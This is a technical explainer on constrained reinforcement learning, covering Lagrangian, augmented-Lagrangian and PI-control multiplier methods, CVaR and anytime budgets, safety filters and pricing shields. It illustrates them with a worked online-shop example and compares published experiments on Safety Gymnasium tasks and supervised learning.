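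With high probability, the strong violation over T episodes is therefore bounded by a constant, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with last-iterate convergence had bounds that grew like T^0.93 and T^(6/7). The main drawback is that the total reward lost relative to the best feasible policy can grow like T^(5/6), compared with √T for methods whose guarantees apply only to the average of their policies.

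The constant may be very large, because the proof allows violations throughout a first phase whose length grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps in an episode. The safety margin also shrinks only as t^(−1/6), so it takes a million episodes to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ in their experiments because the theoretical value was too cautious. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero in random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, but the proof doesn't cover a margin that small. Running the algorithm also requires knowing by how much some policy can exceed the floor, though not which policy.

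### Adding the multiplier to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policies keep switching, so they make the multiplier an input to the agent and keep updating it after training. They train the agent on many sampled multipliers so that it learns a good policy for each. During deployment, the multiplier starts at zero, and the system updates it at regular intervals from the measured rewards.

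The shop's agent would learn to use A when λ is below 2 and C when it is above. When the loop runs on live sessions, the agent then uses A for three sessions in every five, as in the table. Under the conditions of the theorem, the long-run average meets the floor with probability 1, and revenue comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum. The shop can't stop updating λ and keep this mix, because the agent would then use only A or only C.

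The loop can also correct for some changes without retraining. If A's margin dropped from 10 to 6, each session with A would raise λ by more, and the agent would use C half the time, bringing the average back to 18. This works only if the shop can measure margins reliably during deployment and the network has learned a good policy for every multiplier that comes up. Customers would also get different rankings depending on earlier sessions.

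Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated shortfall z to the state instead of the multiplier. Each step then pays

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the accumulated shortfall after the step. The function Φ is zero when there is a surplus, rises quadratically until z reaches some width W, and then continues as a straight line. Its slope does the job of the multiplier. Over a whole run the differences cancel, so the total reward is the ordinary total minus Φ at the final shortfall.

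Suppose the shop chooses W = 100 and a maximum slope of 4. The slope reaches 2, the optimal multiplier, at z = 50. An agent that maximises the new total over 10,000 sessions therefore finishes with an accumulated shortfall of about 50, or 0.005 per session.

The reward function in this enlarged problem stays fixed, whereas a primal-dual loop changes the merged reward with every update of λ. For finite MDPs with unknown transition probabilities and long-run average rewards, the resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret and total violation grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms for the same general class of problems lacked either the √T bounds or the polynomial running time. The measure of violation lets surpluses cancel shortfalls.

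### Augmented Lagrangians

If the shop may use only single policies, B is the best choice at a floor of 18, and damping the multiplier doesn't make B maximise the plain Lagrangian. The augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969, changes the objective. With g for the shortfall of the policy's expected margin, it is

V₀(π) − [ max(0, λ + cg)² − λ² ] / (2c)

where c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, this is revenue minus (c/2) times the squared shortfall, with no bonus for a surplus. For c = 1, the scores are 100 − 32 = 68 for A, 75 for B and 60 for C, so B comes first. The usual update, λ ← max(0, λ + cg), leaves λ at zero because B has a surplus, so the method stays at B.

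B beats A only if the penalty coefficient c is above 25/32, or about 0.78. If revenue doubles in December, c must be above 1.56. Practitioners therefore often increase c during training when the violation doesn't shrink fast enough.

This objective is no longer an expected sum of step rewards, because it squares an expectation. The even mixture of A and C has an expected margin of 20, so it incurs no penalty and scores 80. If the score were an expected sum of rewards, the mixture would score 64, the average of 68 and 60. A standard MDP solver can't directly maximise an objective that squares an expectation, and comparing the scores of all deterministic policies is practical only in small problems.

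Gradient methods can still use the augmented Lagrangian. A small change in the policy has the same effect on it as on an ordinary merged return with a weight of max(0, λ + cg) on margin, where g is the current policy's shortfall. The agent can therefore take a normal policy-gradient step with this weight, then recalculate the weight from the new policy's shortfall.

Augmentation also breaks the tie at λ = 2 when the shop may randomise. With c = 1 and λ = 0, the best mixture plays C 30% of the time, which gives a margin of 16. The shortfall of 2 raises λ to 2. The best mixture for the new objective plays C 40% of the time, which is the correct answer, so λ stays at 2.

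### The cosine-sine problem

Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with one variable to separate these methods:

minimise cos x over x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε

Here ε is a given limit between 0 and 1. The cosine falls and the sine rises as x grows, so the answer is the largest x allowed, x\* = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, x\* is about 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8.

A fixed penalty c turns the objective into cos x + c sin x. This curve bulges upwards between the two ends of the range, so its minimum is always at an end, and no value of c produces the constrained optimum, x = arcsin ε. The objective is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. For c above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible cosine. At c = 1, the two ends tie.

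Using the correct Lagrange multiplier as the penalty doesn't help. For ε = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75. The slope of cos x + 0.75 sin x is zero at x\*, but this point is the curve's maximum, with a value of 1.25.

Plain gradient descent-ascent, which takes one step on x and one on the multiplier in each round, also fails. Depending on ε, the iterates either oscillate around the solution or stop at an end of the range. When Ramirez and colleagues added a proportional term to the multiplier update, x settled at arcsin ε for every limit they tested, and the multiplier settled at its correct value.

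The augmented Lagrangian explains the difference because its squared term adds c cos² x\* to the curvature at the solution. For ε = 0.6, the curvature becomes −1.25 + 0.64c, so x\* is a local minimum once c exceeds about 1.95. In general, c has to exceed (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is about 4.6 for ε = 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues used a coefficient equivalent to c = 12.

The shop has a similar problem if its policy is a fixed setting on a dial from A to C. Suppose revenue at margin m is 75 − 2(m − 20) + 0.05(m − 20)², which passes through all three policies. With a margin floor of 18, the best setting earns 79.2. Every fixed weight leads to one end of the dial, but an augmented Lagrangian with c above 0.1 has a local maximum at the best setting.

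### PI control as an augmented Lagrangian

A proportional term and a squared penalty both solve the cosine-sine problem because they amount to nearly the same algorithm, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. PI control is PID control without the derivative term.

An augmented Lagrangian step uses the weight λ + cg, where λ accumulates past violations and cg depends on the current one. A PI controller computes its multiplier from the same two parts, with the proportional coefficient in place of c. For an equality constraint, neither method cuts the multiplier off at zero, so the two produce exactly the same sequence of policies if their coefficients and starting points match. This holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam.

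When the constraint is a floor or a ceiling, the two methods set negative multipliers to zero at different stages of the calculation, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that they still converge locally to the same points. If the proportional coefficient is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, these points include every local solution that meets some standard regularity conditions, and the methods don't settle at points that aren't local solutions. A larger coefficient also damps oscillations more, but one that is too large makes the problem badly conditioned and can slow training. To choose the coefficient, designers can use established schedules for increasing c.

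This result is local, so training has to start close enough to a solution, and that solution is only guaranteed to be better than the feasible policies near it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove convergence from any starting point only for convex problems with linear equality constraints, so that proof doesn't cover the shop's floor.

The equivalence also requires exactly one gradient step on the policy for each update of the multiplier. After the first step, a PI method continues on the plain Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, while an explicit augmented Lagrangian recalculates the weight at every step. If the shop optimises its policy fully between updates, the PI method returns to A and C. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms take dozens of gradient steps on each batch of episodes, so the equivalence does not cover them. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian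 explicitly in such cases.

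## Constraints that must hold in every episode or at every step

The 60/40 mixture of A and C earns 84 and meets the floor of 18 on average, but it misses the floor in 60% of sessions. If every session must reach 18, the shop can't use A at all. B then earns the most, at 75, and mixing it with C only lowers revenue, so the stricter rule costs the shop 9 per session.

### From average limits to limits at every step

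Several other rules lie between a limit on the average and a limit on every session. To write them as ceilings on a cost, let the cost of a session be the distance of its margin below C's 30. A then costs 20, B costs 10 and C costs nothing, and the floor of 18 becomes a budget b of 12. Write D for the total cost of an episode and cₜ for the cost of step t:

| Constraint | Formula | Best policy for the shop | Revenue |
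|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[D] ≤ b | 60% A, 40% C | 84 |
| Probability of violation (δ = 10%) | P(D > b) ≤ δ | 10% A, 90% B | 77.5 |
| Conditional value at risk (α = 10%) | CVaR_α(D) ≤ b | 2% A, 98% B | 75.5 |
| Budget never exceeded | P(c₀ + … + cₖ ≤ b for every k) = 1 | B | 75 |
| Limit at every step (ξ = 12) | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t | B | 75 |

The last two rows agree because the shop chooses a policy only once per session, so each session counts as one step.

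An expectation constraint permits frequent violations as long as other episodes keep the average within the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal policy can therefore combine occasional catastrophes with needless caution otherwise. A 10% limit on the probability of violation forbids the 60/40 mixture but ignores the size of a violation, so the shop could still use A in one session out of ten even if A lost 1,000 each time.

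Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α(D) = minimum over z of [ z + E[max(0, D − z)] / α ]

If the shop uses A in 10% of sessions, the worst tenth of sessions all use A and have a mean cost of 20. If it uses A in 2% of sessions and B in the rest, the worst tenth is one-fifth A and four-fifths B, with a mean cost of 12. A CVaR limit therefore permits a few violations if other bad episodes stay far enough below the budget. A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the expectation constraint and the 10% limit on violations.

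A random mixture of two policies can break a CVaR limit that each policy meets, because CVaR, unlike a probability, doesn't average across the mixture. The 2/98 mixture of A and B has a CVaR of 12, and so does using A in 6% of sessions and C in the rest. If the shop tosses a coin to choose between these two policies, it uses A 4% of the time, B 49% and C 47%, and the CVaR rises to 14.

Some budgets must not be exceeded even temporarily. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a car, where the cost is the fuel it burns, refuelling is a negative cost, and the budget is the capacity of the tank. With a 50-litre tank, the car can't take a route that burns 60 litres before the first petrol station, even if refuelling there would bring the net cost back under 50 litres by the end of the trip.

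Such a budget still lets the agent use it all in one step. A limit at every step can prevent this, but a limit of ξ on each of H steps allows a total of Hξ, so it keeps the total within b only if ξ is at most b/H.

Robot designers often specify a set of safe states rather than a budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, requires the robot to stay inside the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues explain that this probability is hard to optimise directly, so some researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This expected number is at least as large as the probability of ever being unsafe, because every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step.

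Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps can be far too strict a substitute for limiting the probability of violation. Suppose a robot gets stuck in an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and spends 100 steps there each time. Its probability of violation is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, so it meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability but not on the expected number. Counting only the first unsafe step in each episode makes the two measures equal, but the state then has to record whether the robot has already been unsafe.

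### Working backwards from unavoidable violations

A state can satisfy a limit and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or hold it, and it then moves as many metres as its new speed. At 2 metres from the wall with a speed of 3, the car hasn't hit anything. But even if it brakes to 2, it reaches the wall, and on the next step it can only slow to 1, so it hits the wall.

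If the designer knows how the car moves, a computer can find all such states in advance:

1. Start with every state that complies with the limit.
2. Remove each state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The first pass removes the state at the wall with a speed of 2, because every action from there ends in a crash. The second pass removes the state at 2 metres with a speed of 3. When the passes finish, a car with a speed of 3 is safe only if it has at least 3 metres left, which is the distance it needs to stop.

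The agent may then take only actions whose possible next states all belong to the final set. At 4 metres with a speed of 3, the car has to brake. At 6 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate. Within these restrictions, the agent can train with any standard algorithm.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best safe policy inside such a filter, although many researchers expect the filter to restrict what an agent can learn. Any policy that is certain to respect the limit visits only states in the final set, so a filter built in this way never blocks it. A more cautious filter can block good policies. For example, if the car had to keep an extra 5 metres from the wall, it could never park next to the wall.

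The method requires the designer to know which next states are possible, though not how likely they are. Overlooking a possible state can be serious. If the brakes sometimes fail on a wet road, a car 3 metres from the wall with a speed of 3 isn't safe after all, because a single failure means it reaches the wall without slowing down.

If the model also allows the brakes to fail at any step, independently of earlier failures, a moving car always has some chance of not stopping in time, however far away the wall is. The procedure then removes every state in which the car is moving, and the only safe policy is to stay parked. This is a good reason to limit the probability of a violation when faults are random, rather than require that violations never happen.

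The designer also needs a fallback for states outside the set, where the filter has no safe action to choose. A gust of wind could push a drone into such a state. The size of the computation is another obstacle, since six variables that each take 100 values give 10¹² states to check.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

When the limit applies to a running total, the current state alone doesn't show which actions are safe. An action that costs 10 is fine if the agent has spent nothing of a budget of 12, but not if it has already spent 5. The agent therefore needs the total so far, or equivalently the remaining budget z, as part of its state. After each step,

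zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

with z₀ = b. Dividing by γ accounts for later costs counting less, and without discounting the rule is simply zₜ − cₜ. *Timing is Everything* (2022) uses the undiscounted form for an agent that may intervene at most n times. Its extra state variable starts at n and drops by 1 with each intervention.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that policies that don't track the cost accumulated so far can be arbitrarily bad, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. They must either assume the worst about past costs or risk breaking the limit. Adding the accumulated cost to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP in which the agent may take only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget.

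This rule checks only one step ahead, so the agent can reach a dead end where every action exceeds the budget. Dead ends can't occur if every state has an action with no cost. Otherwise the solver has to find and avoid them.

Randomisation no longer helps the agent. Every policy that a random draw might select has to stay within the budget by itself, so the agent can do at least as well by always using the best one. In the shop example, no mixture of B and C earns more than B. Finding the best policy is still NP-hard, again by reduction from the knapsack problem.

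The difficulty comes from the number of possible cost totals. With whole-number costs and a budget of 12, there are only 13 totals to track, but the number can double at every step if costs can have many decimal places. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives an efficient exact method for costs with few digits.

Under a strict budget, the best return can also change abruptly when the numbers change slightly, as it does when the shop's floor rises just above 20 and rules out B.

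### Penalising episodes that exceed the budget

Restricting actions requires knowing in advance what each one might cost. Instead, the designer can let the agent choose freely and penalise it for exceeding the budget. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, keep the accumulated cost in the state and leave the reward unchanged while the total is within the budget. An episode that exceeds the budget loses λ times its total cost, so the agent maximises

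V₀(π) − λ E[ D, counted only in episodes where D > b ]

An ordinary Lagrangian penalizes cost in every episode but lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. When the limit applies to each episode, C's low cost can't offset A's high cost.

How large λ must be depends on two returns. Let V_free be the best return without any limit, and V_safe the best return of a policy that never exceeds the budget. Jiang and colleagues prove these conditions:

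- For an infinite λ, the solution is the best policy that never exceeds the budget.
- If λ ≥ (V_free − V_safe) / (αb), the solution exceeds the budget with probability at most α.
- If λ ≥ (V_free − V_safe) / φ, the solution meets the expectation constraint. Here φ is b minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur within the budget, counting episodes over the budget as zero.

The proof compares the solution with the best safe policy, which incurs no penalty and scores V_safe. The solution must score at least as much, and its return is at most V_free, so its expected penalty is at most V_free − V_safe. Each episode that exceeds the budget b adds more than λb to the penalty. The probability of such an episode is therefore at most (V_free − V_safe)/(λb), which gives the condition for α.

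For the shop, V_free is 100 and V_safe is 75. With a 10% limit on violations, the bound is λ ≥ 25/(0.1 × 12), or about 20.8. With the expectation constraint, φ is 12 − 10 = 2, so the bound is λ ≥ 12.5. Both bounds are much larger than necessary, because A already scores less than B once λ exceeds 1.25.

At either value of λ, the solution is B, which satisfies every rule in the table above. But B earns less than the best policies, which earn 77.5 under the 10% limit and 84 under the expectation constraint. The two finite conditions guarantee that the policy complies, but not that it is optimal. With a budget of exactly 10, φ would be zero and the condition for the expectation constraint would give no finite λ.

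The designer usually doesn't know V_free or V_safe before training. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a set penalty and lower it by 5% at a time, down to a minimum, as long as the costliest recent episode stays within the budget.

They also consider a penalty on the excess alone, λ × max(0, D − b). For every positive λ, the solution is the best policy under some limit on the expected excess. They call the expected excess CVaR, but it isn't the mean of the worst cases. However, the designer chooses λ rather than the limit. In the shop, A is best for λ below 3.125 and B is best above it, so the expected excess is either 8 or 0. Like a fixed multiplier, the penalty can't reliably select mixtures of A and B.

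Moghimi and Ávila Pires adjust the multiplier during training and limit the expected excess to a small tolerance. They compared this with an ordinary expectation constraint on a Safety Gymnasium task in which a simulated car must reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the expectation constraint, the average cost was just under the budget, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. Limiting the excess made large overruns rarer and lowered the return only slightly.

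The agent takes the budget as an input, so users can also change it without retraining. In the same task, one trained agent earned more as its budget grew, with smaller gains at higher budgets. A shop could use these results to decide how strict a budget to set. This works only for budgets within the range used in training.

Penalties don't require a model of the environment, but the agent has to exceed the budget during training to learn the penalty for doing so. The system also has to measure costs promptly. If customers return products weeks later, the shop's record of the margin in a session is wrong when the agent needs it. When the environment changes, the record of past spending stays accurate, but the agent may misjudge how much of the budget to save.

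### Correcting each action

Some limits apply directly to the action, such as a cap on a motor's force or a rule about prices. The agent can then propose whatever it likes, and a separate module, called a shield, replaces a forbidden proposal with a permitted one. A common choice is the nearest permitted action, or projection:

ã = the permitted action that minimises ‖ã − a‖²

where a is the proposal. Suppose a seller may charge two groups of customers prices that differ by at most 2. If the agent proposes 8 and 4, the projection moves each price by 1, to 7 and 5.

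*Fairness-Constrained Dynamic Pricing via Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on such pricing rules. A simulated firm has 30 periods to sell a fixed stock, after which unsold units are worthless. In each period it sets a price between 1 and 10 for each group of customers, and one customer from each group decides whether to buy. The groups differ in how strongly they react to price. The tests use two markets, one with two groups and 50 units and the other with five groups and 120 units.

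Qiao and colleagues' agent, Shield-SAC, adds the projection to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They compare it with two other agents based on SAC. One is penalized for each forbidden proposal, which is replaced with a price of 5.5 for everyone. The other uses a Lagrange multiplier, and the firm charges the prices it proposes even when they are forbidden. For two groups, they also compute the best possible policy, which requires knowing how customers respond to prices.

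The table gives the average revenue over 1,000 test runs, with the share of periods that broke the rule in brackets where it isn't zero:

| Market and largest permitted price gap | Best possible | Penalty | Lagrangian | Shield-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, gap of 2 | 159.0 | 148.5 | 162.4 (62%) | 156.0 |
| Two groups, gap of 1 | 151.3 | 146.1 | 149.1 (8%) | 149.7 |
| Five groups, gap of 2 | not computed | 417.2 | 437.3 | 472.3 |
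| Five groups, gap of 1 | not computed | 416.6 | 431.8 | 441.3 |

Shield-SAC never broke the rule in training or testing. In the two-group market, its revenue was between 1% and 4% below the best possible at every stock level and price gap that Qiao and colleagues tried. The Lagrangian agent beat the best permitted policy in one case, but only by breaking the rule in most periods. The rule hardly mattered when stock was low. A five-group firm with 30 units earned about 291 with either the shield or the penalty, because it charged every group a high price anyway.

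The best policy for two groups sets the price gap exactly at the limit in most states. Projection suits such problems because it moves forbidden prices only to the edge of the permitted set. The agent trained with the penalty learned to keep prices much closer together than the limit required.

The Lagrangian agent is a weaker baseline than it could have been. As Qiao and colleagues describe it, the multiplier rises after a violation but never falls, and the penalty applies to the whole price gap, not just the part above the limit. Both choices encourage too much caution, and the agent was overly cautious with five groups. The study is good evidence that a shield can enforce a price rule with little loss of performance, but it is therefore weaker evidence that a shield beats a well-designed Lagrangian method. The study also used only simulated customers.

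The price rule is an easy case because it is fully known and prices in one period don't affect which prices it permits in the next. The shield therefore doesn't need to look ahead or predict demand, and the rule holds even if customers change their behaviour, though revenue may fall. For the toy car, a shield that only checked for an immediate crash would fail, so it would first need the set of safe states from the backward computation. Qiao and colleagues note that limits on long-run averages or cumulative budgets also require something beyond their shield.

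Projection works best when the permitted set is convex, because then there is exactly one nearest action and standard software finds it quickly. The price rule and the price range amount to 30 inequalities with five groups and 10,100 with 100 groups, and the firm has to compute the projection again in every period.

An agent trained with a shield still needs it after training. The shield changes proposed prices of 8 and 4, or of 9 and 3, to 7 and 5, so both proposals earn the same revenue and training does not favor the smaller gap. Qiao and colleagues found that their trained networks routinely proposed forbidden prices, so deploying one without its shield would break the rule.

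### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier gives risk the same weight in every state. If it is high enough to keep a robot away from obstacles, it may also make the robot too cautious in open space. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state x.

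One such constraint uses F(x), the discounted number of future violations when the agent starts from state x. F(x) is zero exactly when the agent will never break the limit, so the constraint is F(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.

Earlier methods trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent, which made training oscillate. Raising the multiplier near an obstacle also raises it in neighbouring states, because the network generalises, and the policy then overreacts there. Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, which responds to a violation at once. They also calculate a target for each state,

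max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where ρ is the strength of the squared penalty, and train the network to match these targets. In their tests, an agent with the same squared penalty but gradient ascent on the multipliers oscillated more.

The full method had the best overall combination of return and safety among eight algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. The multipliers around obstacles rose as a robot's speed increased, consistent with the longer distance a faster robot needs to brake. These are the same kinds of states that the backward computation removes for the toy car, but the network learned to identify them without a model of the robot's motion.

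However, learning them from experience gives no guarantee. The convergence proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly. It also assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the violations are convex in it, which isn't generally true of MDPs.

Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the limit from F(x) ≤ 0 to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state meets this limit if it has a 10% chance of one immediate violation, or if a single violation is certain to follow 230 steps later. The tolerance allows the multipliers to fall, which they couldn't do under the original limit because F is never negative. But the relaxed limit is no longer a hard constraint. If someone moves the obstacles to places the robot can't observe, the learned multipliers will also be wrong until the robot has had new violations to learn from.

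### Violations during training

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers limits that must hold with probability 1, even while the agent is learning, on total cost, on unsafe states and on each step. Whether this is possible depends on what the designer knows beforehand. For limits at every step, Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, distinguishes between known and unknown constraint functions. An agent that knows them can restrict itself to permitted actions and use a standard learning algorithm. Otherwise, violations are inevitable, because the agent has to try an action to find out whether it is allowed.

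When some violations are acceptable, an algorithm can limit them. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, prove that, with high probability, the average excess in expected cost after k episodes shrinks roughly as 1/√k. After 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average excess is about a tenth as large, but the bound on the total is about ten times as large. To encourage exploration, their algorithm deliberately underestimates the costs of actions it has rarely tried, which makes early violations more likely.

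Brantley and colleagues also study a budget that covers all of learning, where the agent must stop when the budget runs out. This kind of budget suits a company that has set aside a fixed sum for experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy at the end of training respects any limit in later episodes.

### Combining a trained constraint with a filter

A shop could train its agent on revenue alone and add a filter when the agent goes live. Every session would then respect the limit, but the shop might earn much less than it could. Suppose a session has two pages and a budget of 12. A promotion on the first page costs 10 and brings in 20, and one on the second page costs 10 and brings in 50. An agent trained without the limit tries to run both. The filter allows the first but blocks the second because only 2 of the budget is left, so the shop brings in 20. An agent trained with the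 limit skips the first promotion and runs the second, which brings in 50.

Prytula says that guardrails alone don't determine which feasible policy is best. A filter checks each action as it arrives, so it can permit one that wastes a later opportunity. Training the agent with the filter in place solves this problem, provided that the agent's state includes the remaining budget.

Training with the constraint isn't enough either. Prytula's course materials set a target of less than 1% violations per constraint at the end of training. If that rate applied to sessions, a shop with a million sessions a day could have up to 10,000 violations of each constraint daily. The rate could rise when shoppers or products change. A filter checks the actual action, so it doesn't depend on the policy behaving as it did in training.

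The two layers can also enforce different limits. The shop could train its agent to keep the average margin at 18, as the bank requires, and use a filter to block any ranking with a predicted margin below 5. It needs both because the filter can't choose the 60/40 mixture of A and C, and a constraint on the average still allows an occasional disastrous session.

The filter is only as reliable as its data. If a supplier raises its prices and nobody updates the cost table, the agent and the filter will both overestimate the margin, and the filter will pass rankings that lose money. Prytula recommends independent safety layers, which for this shop means checking the filter's predicted margins against the accounts.

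## Experiments comparing constrained training with fixed weights

In theory, the right fixed weight can achieve much of what a learned multiplier does. The difficulty of finding that weight depends on the task, the learning algorithm and the tuning, so it has to be determined by experiment. The most extensive comparison is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026).

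### Simulated robots with a cost limit

Spoor's team used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In four of them, a small robot moves around a flat area to do things such as reaching goals or pushing objects, while avoiding certain places and things. In the other four, a robot with jointed legs runs forward as fast as it can under a speed limit. The agent must maximise its return while keeping its expected cost under a limit.

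For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the resulting returns against costs. They then chose two cost limits per task and, at each limit, compared a fixed multiplier picked from the plot, the ordinary gradient update, and a PID controller. They ran every configuration with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. All runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

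The table shows the average return for four of the tasks over the last 5% of training, with the average cost in brackets:

| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
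| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862 (5) | 2,746 (22) | 2,965 (17) |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (1) | 3,387 (28) | 3,332 (19) |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

The ranking changes with the limit. On the Circle task, the fixed multiplier is best at a limit of 10 and the PID update at 25, while on the half-cheetah the PID update is best at 10 and the fixed multiplier at 25. Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update has the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the PID update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, the Goal task with a limit of 25, no method met the limit.

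Many of these wins are small compared with the variation between runs. On the Circle task with a limit of 10, the fixed multiplier leads by 1.0, but the standard deviation is 3.4 for the fixed multiplier and 5.3 for the gradient update. The study is good evidence that no method is always best, but weaker evidence about which one to use on a given task.

The automatic updates also exceeded the limit in some cases. The gradient update did so in four of the 16 cases, by at most 11%. The PID update did so in seven, and on the Goal task with a limit of 10, its cost was nearly three times the limit. It also had by far the highest return in that case, so comparing returns alone would be misleading.

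This result may reflect the settings more than PID control itself. The controller's integral coefficient was 0.0001 and the step size of the gradient update was 0.035, so by the paper's formulas the gradient update reacts 350 times as strongly to the same accumulated excess. If the controller updates once per batch of 20,000 steps, an excess of 17 throughout training adds only about 3 to the multiplier. The derivative coefficient was zero, which made this PI control. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting.

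The table doesn't show that the fixed multipliers had the advantage of being chosen using 250 training runs per task. Even so, the resulting costs exceeded the limit in seven cases and fell far below it in others, such as the Circle task with a limit of 25, where the cost was 4.8. Spoor's team attributed one of these misses to the smoothing of the curve they used to choose the multiplier.

Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. On the hopping robot with a limit of 25, the gradient update had an average cost of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2 across runs, so several of the ten runs probably ended above 25. Spoor's team ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

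They also recommend testing at several limits, because a limit can matter a great deal in one range and hardly at all in another, which a benchmark with only one limit could easily miss. On the Circle task, return drops steeply when the allowed cost falls below about 20, but raising the allowed cost above that level increases return only slightly.

### Landing on a target in supervised learning

Ramirez and colleagues measured more directly how hard it is to tune a weight. Their experiments use supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. This makes the problem easier than in reinforcement learning in one important respect, because the data don't change as the model learns.

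In the first experiment, a linear classifier had to sort 400 points into two equally large classes, but its average predicted probability for class 0 had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a learned multiplier. These are some of the results, with training accuracy in brackets:

| Value | Average probability when used as a penalty | Average probability when used as a step size |
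|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% (99.8%) | 59.6% (96.3%) |
| 0.1 | 50.2% (99.8%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 1 | 54.2% (99.5%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 2.15 | 75.0% (74.0%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 100 | 99.5% (50.0%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes came within one percentage point of the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to reach it in time. None of the 20 fixed penalties hit the target. The closest overshot to 75%, and its accuracy was ten points lower than with the learned multiplier.

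The learned multiplier settled at about 1.83, between two of the penalties Ramirez and colleagues tried, 1 and 2.15. They accept that a finer grid might well contain a penalty that works. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty, but it doesn't rule out reaching the solution with the penalty method.

The second experiment trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. Ramirez's team searched for a penalty by bisection, starting from one value that was too low and one that was too high. The seven runs left 84.5%, 25.3%, 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5% of the weights active. The search stopped at 50.5% because its tolerance was one percentage point, although this was slightly over the limit and the sixth run had already met it.

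They argue that overshooting such a target hurts performance, but their results here barely show this. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one that kept only a quarter of the weights.

A constrained run took 5.2% longer than a penalised one in the first experiment and 1.6% longer in the second. At 8.2 minutes each, the seven penalised runs of the second experiment take about 57 minutes, compared with 8.3 minutes for one constrained run. This saving depends on the constrained run succeeding the first time, for which the paper cites earlier work on the same sparsity problem.

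### Stability with one constraint and with several

In reinforcement learning, the multiplier has to respond to noisy estimates from a policy that keeps changing. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, compares algorithms on four tasks with five random seeds each. PPO with the ordinary gradient update for the multiplier swung widely above and below the cost limit during training, while the PID version had much smaller extremes. However, the analysis excludes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it may understate the extremes.

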